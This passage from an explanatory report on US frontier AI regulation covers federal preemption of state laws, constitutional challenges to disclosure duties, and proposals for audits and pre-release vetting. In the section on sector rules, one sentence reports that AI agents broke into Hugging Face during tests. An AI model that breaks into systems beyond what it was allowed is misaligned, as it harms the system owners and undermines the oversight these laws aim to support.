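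### The dispute over preemption

Opponents of state regulation want a stronger measure, preemption, in which federal law would displace state law. States could then no longer enforce their own duties, even if they thought the federal replacement inadequate.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, including those that might unconstitutionally compel disclosure. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remained in force a year later. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether the option to follow federal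 standards would protect the state laws from a challenge under the order.

The most developed bill is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft on 4 June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the bill's duties to publish a framework and a model report closely follow the state laws, including the 30-day deadline for publishing changes.

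A developer that already complies with SB 53 would therefore have little new to write. The dispute is mainly about what states would lose. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody had formally introduced the draft in Congress by early December, and a new Congress begins on 3 January.

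Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate federal framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules. Londono says experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of state rules to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

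The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a constitutional version of this argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Courts have read the Constitution as preventing states from excessively burdening trade with other states. The firm says that many state AI bills would cost people elsewhere far more than they would benefit the state's own residents, and would burden small developers with no ties to the state. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in lighter rules. Its argument is also weaker against SB 53 than against a broad AI law, because SB 53's fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

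How much work a national law would save depends on how much the state laws differ. If complying with one state's law takes 1,000 hours and each near-copy adds 100, then complying in three states takes 1,200 hours, and a single national law would save only 200. If 20 states each wrote their own definitions and each law after the first added 500 hours, the total would be 10,500 hours and a national law would save 9,500. So far the three frontier laws look much more like the first case. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard built up from state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism", MultiState reported. The case for preemption would become much stronger if other states wrote laws that differed more.

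Legislators can also learn from differences between states, which CSIS describes as laboratories trying out a variety of approaches. New York will test whether developers can pay for a competent regulator, and Illinois will test whether audits find problems that companies' own reports leave out. These experiments are imperfect because the same few developers will be subject to all the laws and will probably adopt the strictest practice everywhere. But a three-year freeze would prevent states from running them. Illinois's audit duty starts in January 2028, so a bill passed in 2027 could stop it before the first audit.

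Congress could set a national minimum and let states add to it, or override only state duties that duplicate the federal ones. A state would then accept the federal safety framework but could require an audit of it. Companies would lose some of the certainty they want, but legislators could still find out whether audits are worth their cost.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment also limits what a government can make a company say. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products, such as a list of ingredients. They are much stricter about laws that make someone express an opinion. To defend such a law, the state must show that it serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, and most laws fail this test.

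A California law known as AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these reports probably violated the First Amendment. A company cannot say what it counts as hate speech without taking a position on a contested question, and the law made companies describe their policies in categories the state had chosen. California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

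Elon Musk's company xAI is now testing the same limit in a challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

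The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, sides with California on this claim. Its statement *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. On this view, requiring developers to tell customers what went into a model increases the flow of information that the First Amendment exists to protect.

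SB 53's safety framework requirement would be more vulnerable in court than some of its other requirements. A model's release date and the languages it supports are plainly facts, and a confidential incident report resembles many other filings that companies make to regulators. For the framework, a developer could argue that the likelihood of AI causing a catastrophe is contested, and that the law makes it publish an opinion on the subject. California could answer that the framework describes the company's own procedures for its own product, in words the company chooses.

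That answer would be weaker if the state prescribed the wording. A standard template with official risk levels would make frameworks easier to compare, one of the main improvements researchers want, but it would also more closely resemble the categories that caused AB 587 to fail. Questions about facts, such as how many times a developer ran a test and how often the model succeeded, would help readers without raising the same problem.

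### A starting point or not enough

Some people who are usually wary of regulation now support disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute in October 2026, John Bailey compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. One reason he gives is that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments, which is close to the reasoning behind California's "trust but verify" approach.

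Howell (2026), at the same institute, puts less weight on the developers. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. A hospital knows better than OpenAI what would happen if its scheduling system failed. But a hospital cannot inspect the model, and it had no part in the tests during which agents broke into Hugging Face. Rules for users would therefore complement disclosure by developers rather than replace it.

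Other groups think disclosure relies too much on trust. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls for independent auditors to examine developers' safety procedures as accountants examine their finances. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) goes further, proposing government examinations, accredited private verifiers and, eventually, one government-assigned verifier for each type of risk. Developers would also report confidentially, every quarter and after any material change, on how far AI was automating their research. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, noted that these reports would show Washington more about how AI helps build new models, just as the White House task force was shaping its relationship with developers.

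Stronger checking would still cost a large developer little money. If each of four verifiers needed 1,100 hours, as METR did at Anthropic, and charged $300 an hour, the total would be about $1.3 million, or 0.03 per cent of a $5 billion research budget. For the developer with a $20 million budget, it would be more than 6 per cent, so such a rule would need a high threshold. Finding enough qualified verifiers and protecting the secrets they would see would be harder than covering the cost.

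Requiring approval before release would add the cost of delay. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release, but notes that the federal centre that would have to support it is understaffed. If a new model would earn its developer $100 million a month, a two-week wait would cost nearly $50 million in delayed income, far more than all the filings and audits above. Waits can also grow. American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before proceeding, and O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 official report which found that these studies cost between $250,000 and $2 million but took an average of 1,675 days.

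Disclosure duties avoid that cost, but they cannot stop a release that an official would have refused under a vetting rule. Vetting would justify its much higher cost only if officials could recognise a dangerous model in the time they had. Disclosure laws have only begun to collect the kind of evidence officials would need to do that.
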